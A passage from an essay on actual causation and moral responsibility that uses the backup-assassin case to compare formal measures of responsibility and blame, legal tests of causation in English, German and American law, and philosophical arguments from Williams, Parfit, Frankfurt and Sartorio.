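| Assassin's poisoning, no backup | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Assassin's poisoning, Backup ready | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Backup's readiness | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lightning, if lightning or match is enough | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| One vote in an 11–0 win | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Only the 2004 clause distinguishes Assassin from the lightning. Under the 2015 definition, the degree of responsibility also falls with every extra backup. With nine backups, we would have to freeze nine variables, and the person who poisoned Victim would have a degree of 1/10. A gang could then reduce its killer's degree of responsibility by hiring more backups, even if they never had to act.

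*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) describes an assassin who acts as their own backup. The assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water, and always takes the second if the water is still clean. The assassin poisons the water at the first chance, and the victim dies. The assassin's degree of responsibility is 1/2, but it would have been 1 without the plan to use the second chance, so the measure assigns less responsibility to a more determined killer. The paper restores the degree to 1 by not counting the agent's own later actions. This doesn't help when the backup is another person, because the agent then has no later action to exclude.

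Chockler and Halpern say that the degree of responsibility measures, to some extent, whether there were other potential causes. A degree of 1/2 indicates that there was another potential cause, and does not mean that the assassin committed half of a murder.

### What the agent believed

We calculate the degree of responsibility as if we knew all the facts. Chockler and Halpern use "blame" for a measure that allows for the agent's uncertainty. It is the average degree of responsibility the act would have across the situations the agent considers possible before acting, weighted by their probabilities.

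Their example is a firing squad of ten excellent marksmen. One rifle contains live bullets and the rest contain blanks, and none of the marksmen knows which is which. They all shoot, and the prisoner dies. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. But each thought there was one chance in ten that he had the live bullets, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10. A doctor who kills a patient with a drug may also have a degree of responsibility of 1 but a degree of blame of 0, if the doctor had no idea the drug was dangerous. A lawyer could reply that blame should depend on what the doctor ought to have believed.

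Suppose Assassin assigns probability r to Backup's being ready. On the 2004 clause, Assassin's degree of responsibility is 1 whether or not Backup is ready, so the degree of blame is also 1. If we exclude odd settings, the degree of responsibility is 1/2 if Backup is ready and 1 if not. The degree of blame is then (1 − r) × 1 + r × 1/2, or 1 − r/2, so Assassin is less to blame the more confident Assassin is that Backup is ready.

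Backup's degree of blame for standing by depends on the probability q that Backup assigns to Assassin going through with the poisoning. Backup's readiness has a degree of responsibility of 0 if Assassin acts and 1 if Assassin doesn't, so Backup's degree of blame is 1 − q. If Backup is almost certain that Assassin will act, the degree of blame is close to 0, even though Backup is no less willing to kill.

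Chockler and Halpern deliberately left intentions and the alternatives open to the agent out of their definition of responsibility, and say that both seem necessary for moral questions. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner 2018) defines intention and blameworthiness in terms of what an agent believes and how much the agent values each outcome. It treats these, along with actual causation, as the key ingredients of moral responsibility. This makes it easier to say how the assassins differ, since both intended Victim to die but only Assassin caused the death.

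### Courts and preempted causes

The legal scholar Richard Wright, who developed the NESS test, discussed a case in which Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it. Before the poison takes effect, David shoots Pamela, who dies instantly. David's shot, not Claire's poison, caused her death. But removing either one alone would not have prevented her death, so neither was a cause under the but-for test.

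The test is right about Claire, and courts have had little trouble deciding cases like hers. In the English case *R v White* (1910), a man put cyanide in his mother's drink, but she died, probably of heart failure, before the poison could have killed her. He was not guilty of murder because he had not caused her death, but the court upheld his conviction for attempted murder.

David is the harder case for the test. Everyone dies eventually, so in practice lawyers treat killing as making someone die sooner than they otherwise would have. David shortened Pamela's life by only a few minutes, but that is enough to count as killing her. The same reasoning does not show that Assassin killed Victim if Backup's poison would have killed Victim at exactly the same time.

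Wright's own solution was to ask which conditions were sufficient for the death. He held that the poisoned tea would have been a cause only if Pamela had been alive when the poison took effect. Halpern objects that the poisoning and the drinking were sufficient without this condition, at least in the ordinary sense of the word, because Pamela would either be killed by the poison or already be dead when it took effect. Halpern thinks the test needs causal models to define "sufficient".

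We can put Wright's condition into such a model. Let S be 1 if David shoots, C be 1 if Claire poisons the tea that Pamela drinks, and T be 1 if the poison takes effect while Pamela is alive:

T = (1 − S) × C

D = max(S, T)

These are the equations for the two assassins, with David as Assassin and Claire as Backup. If we hold T at its actual value of 0, the death depends on David's shot.

German criminal lawyers do something very similar without equations. They call a backup a *Reserveursache*, or reserve cause. When they ask whether the result would have occurred without the defendant's act, they remove that act but do not add a reserve cause that never took effect. In a well-known textbook example, the father of a murder victim pushes the executioner aside and carries out the execution himself. The condemned man would have died at the same moment anyway, but the father still caused his death.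 In the assassin case, removing Assassin's act without adding Backup's amounts to holding B at 0.

American rules deal more explicitly with two causes that both run to completion. The Restatement (Third) of Torts states the but-for test in section 26 and adds an exception in section 27. When several acts occur and each alone would have been a but-for cause of the harm at the same time, each is a factual cause. The exception covers two fires that merge and burn down a house when either fire alone would have destroyed it.

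The exception does not fit the backup assassin, because only one person poisoned the coffee. We could treat Backup's standing by as a second act, since it would have led to Victim's death if Assassin had not acted. But then section 27 would make both assassins causes, which is the same wrong result that the 2005 definition gives when we leave B out of the model. A judge would surely hold Assassin liable, but because Assassin's poison was in the cup, not because of the wording of either section.

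The Model Penal Code, which has influenced criminal law in many American states, keeps the but-for test and adjusts the description of the result instead. Its commentary considers a victim who suffers two mortal wounds at once. If we describe the result as death from two mortal blows, it depends on each attacker. We could likewise describe Victim's death as death from Assassin's poison, but this is circular in the same way as the fragile-events reply.

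In *Burrage v. United States*, the drug case from the first section, Marcus Burrage sold heroin to Joshua Banka, who took it along with several other drugs and died. Medical experts testified that the heroin had contributed to his death, but could not say that he would have lived without it. The government argued that a contribution was enough for the longer sentence. The Supreme Court rejected this argument, pointing out that something can be a but-for cause even when many other factors contribute to the result. If someone poisons a man already weakened by several diseases, the poison is a but-for cause of his death so long as he would have lived without it.

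Assassin's poison was enough to kill by itself, so the case falls under the question the Court left open. But the Court mentioned the exception because of the usual example, in which two attackers inflict fatal wounds at the same moment, so its opinion doesn't settle how to treat a case with a backup who never attacks.

Pollution cases raise a similar question about people who do act. In Halpern's example, one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, another dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill them, their death depends on both companies. If 50 is enough, the companies are a joint cause under the 2015 definition. If it takes 80, only the larger polluter is a cause under that definition, although Halpern says that lawyers typically want to count the smaller one as a contributing cause. He suggests using the degree of blame, because if the smaller polluter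 didn't know how much the other would dump, it had some reason to think that its 60 kilograms might matter.

Even after a court has decided who caused a harm, what would have happened otherwise can affect how much the defendant pays. In *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Electric*, a 1932 New Hampshire case, a boy lost his balance on a bridge, grabbed an electric wire as he fell and died from the shock. The court held that if the fall would have killed him anyway, the power company had deprived him of only a few moments of life. The company's wire could therefore be the cause of his death even though the damages depended on how much he had lost because of it.

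### What Backup may be guilty of

Backup did not kill Victim but may still have committed a serious crime. If the two assassins agreed that one of them would kill Victim, both may be guilty of conspiracy to murder, though many places also require some step towards carrying out the agreement.

Backup may also be guilty of attempted murder. The Model Penal Code lists lying in wait among the acts that can be enough for an attempt. Backup planned to kill Victim only if Assassin didn't do it first, but under the Code a conditional purpose still counts unless the condition removes the harm that the law aims to prevent. This condition doesn't remove the harm, because Victim dies either way. The charge would be harder to prove in England, because the Criminal Attempts Act 1981 requires an act that is more than merely preparatory, and Backup may have done nothing except wait.

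If Backup's presence encouraged Assassin, Backup may even be guilty of the murder as an accomplice. Accomplices need not make a difference to the outcome. In 1894, the Supreme Court of Alabama considered the case of John Tally, a judge who had told a telegraph operator not to deliver a warning to a man whose killers were on their way. The court held that Tally was an accomplice if his help made the killing easier, even if the man would have died without it.

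Courts can punish Backup without deciding that Backup caused the death. But many legal systems punish murder more severely than attempted murder, so Backup's sentence may depend on whether Backup caused the death. Philosophers disagree about whether this difference in punishment is fair, since it may be that Backup did not kill Victim only because Assassin acted first.

### "Someone else would have done it"

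Assassin might offer the excuse that someone else would have killed Victim anyway. This is true and, as we saw with decision theory, it matters when Assassin is choosing what to do.

In a 1973 essay, Bernard Williams imagined a more sympathetic person in this position. George, an unemployed chemist, opposes chemical and biological weapons but could get a job developing them. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job and probably do more harm. A utilitarian would tell George to accept. Williams objected that this reasoning treats George's own part in the work as if it mattered no more than anyone else's, and so ignores his integrity.

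Assassin argues that holding back would have achieved nothing, and that Assassin is therefore not responsible for the death. This argument assumes that people are responsible only for outcomes they could have changed. On that assumption, if two assassins are each prepared to step in for the other, whoever kills Victim can make the same excuse, and nobody is responsible for the murder. It is also hard to see why Backup's willingness to do something terrible should make it less terrible for Assassin to do it.

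Derek Parfit took a different approach in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). If two people shoot a victim at the same moment and either shot alone would have been fatal, neither shooter leaves the victim worse off than the other would have alone. Parfit argued that each still acts wrongly, because an act can be wrong as one of a set of acts that together harm someone. He held that the people who together do the harm are the smallest group who could have prevented it by all acting differently.

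In the poisoning case, that group consists of Assassin and Backup. Parfit's principle therefore blocks Assassin's excuse, but it puts Backup in the same position. This is the joint dependence described in the first section. To explain why only one of them is a killer, we still need to know who caused the death.

### A standby who ensures the act

Harry Frankfurt's 1969 paper *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* uses a backup to attack the principle that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. Its example is the story of Jones and the neuroscientist that Lewis discussed. In a standard version, the backup is Black, who wants Jones to kill Smith and is ready to make him do it if necessary. Jones kills Smith for his own reasons, and Black never intervenes. Jones could not have avoided killing Smith, yet he seems fully responsible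 for it.

Frankfurt argued that Black's presence made the act unavoidable without helping to bring it about. We accept "I couldn't have done otherwise" as an excuse when it explains why someone acted. It doesn't explain why Jones acted, because he would have done the same if Black had not been there.

The case has the same structure as the backup assassin. Let J be 1 if Jones decides for himself to kill Smith, K be 1 if Black takes control, and E be 1 if Jones kills Smith:

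K = 1 − J

E = max(J, K)

J is 1 and K is 0. If we hold K at 0, whether Jones kills Smith depends on Jones's own decision, just as Victim's death depends on Assassin when we hold B at 0.

But Backup ensures only that Victim dies, whereas Black ensures that Jones himself does the killing. Assassin could have walked away, and then Backup would have been the murderer. So Assassin can't use the principle that Frankfurt attacked to excuse poisoning the coffee. To deny responsibility for the death, Assassin needs a different principle, that people are responsible for an outcome only if they could have prevented it.

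Peter van Inwagen defended principles of this kind in his 1978 paper *Ability and Responsibility*. He considered a case in which Gunnar shoots and kills Ridley, but something else would have killed Ridley if Gunnar had not. Van Inwagen thought that events with different causes are different events, so Gunnar could have prevented the particular death Ridley died. Gunnar can therefore be responsible for that death, though not for the fact that Ridley is dead. This is the fragile-events reply again, and it has the strange consequence that Assassin would be responsible for Victim's death but not for the fact that Victim is dead.

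The backup assassin case also avoids a difficulty in Frankfurt's case, where Black has to know what Jones will decide before Jones decides it. Robert Kane and David Widerker, among others, have asked how this is possible. If some earlier sign guarantees the decision, then anyone who thinks that freedom is incompatible with determinism will deny that Jones decides freely. If the sign doesn't guarantee it, Jones could still have decided otherwise. Backup doesn't need to predict a decision, because Backup can wait and check whether the poison is in the cup.

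Carolina Sartorio developed Frankfurt's explanation in *Causation and Free Will* (2016). On her view, whether people act freely depends only on the actual causes of what they do. Jones's reasons are among those causes and Black's readiness is not, so Black's presence makes no difference to whether Jones acts freely. This explanation requires causation without dependence, since Jones would have killed Smith whatever his reasons had been. If Northcott is right that an event cannot cause what would have happened anyway, Jones's reasons did not cause his act, and Sartorio's explanation fails.

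Her principle that an event and its absence would not both have caused the same outcome makes the explanation harder to defend. If Jones had not decided to kill Smith, Black would have noticed and made him do it. To keep the principle, we have to say that the absence of Jones's decision would not have been a cause of the killing, and likewise for Assassin's holding back. That has some appeal, since if Assassin had gone home and Backup had poisoned the coffee, we would not hold Assassin responsible for the death. But holding back might still have been a cause of the death, even if Assassin would not have been to blame.

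Sartorio has also argued that people can be responsible for an outcome without causing it. In an example from a 2004 paper, a chemical plant will explode unless two employees in different rooms press their buttons at the same time. Each decides to keep reading a magazine, and the plant explodes. In another version, one of the buttons is stuck. The employee with the working button still doesn't press it, but is not responsible for the explosion, because pressing it would not have prevented it. Sartorio argues that this employee's failure to press the button was not a cause of the explosion in either version. When both buttons work, each employee is still responsible for the explosion, because each is responsible for the fact that they did not both press, and that fact caused the explosion.

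Someone who denies that Assassin caused the death might borrow this idea. They might say that the cause was the fact that at least one assassin was prepared to poison Victim, and that Assassin is responsible for the death because Assassin is responsible for that fact. But Backup is responsible for that fact in the same way, so Backup would be as responsible for the death as Assassin.
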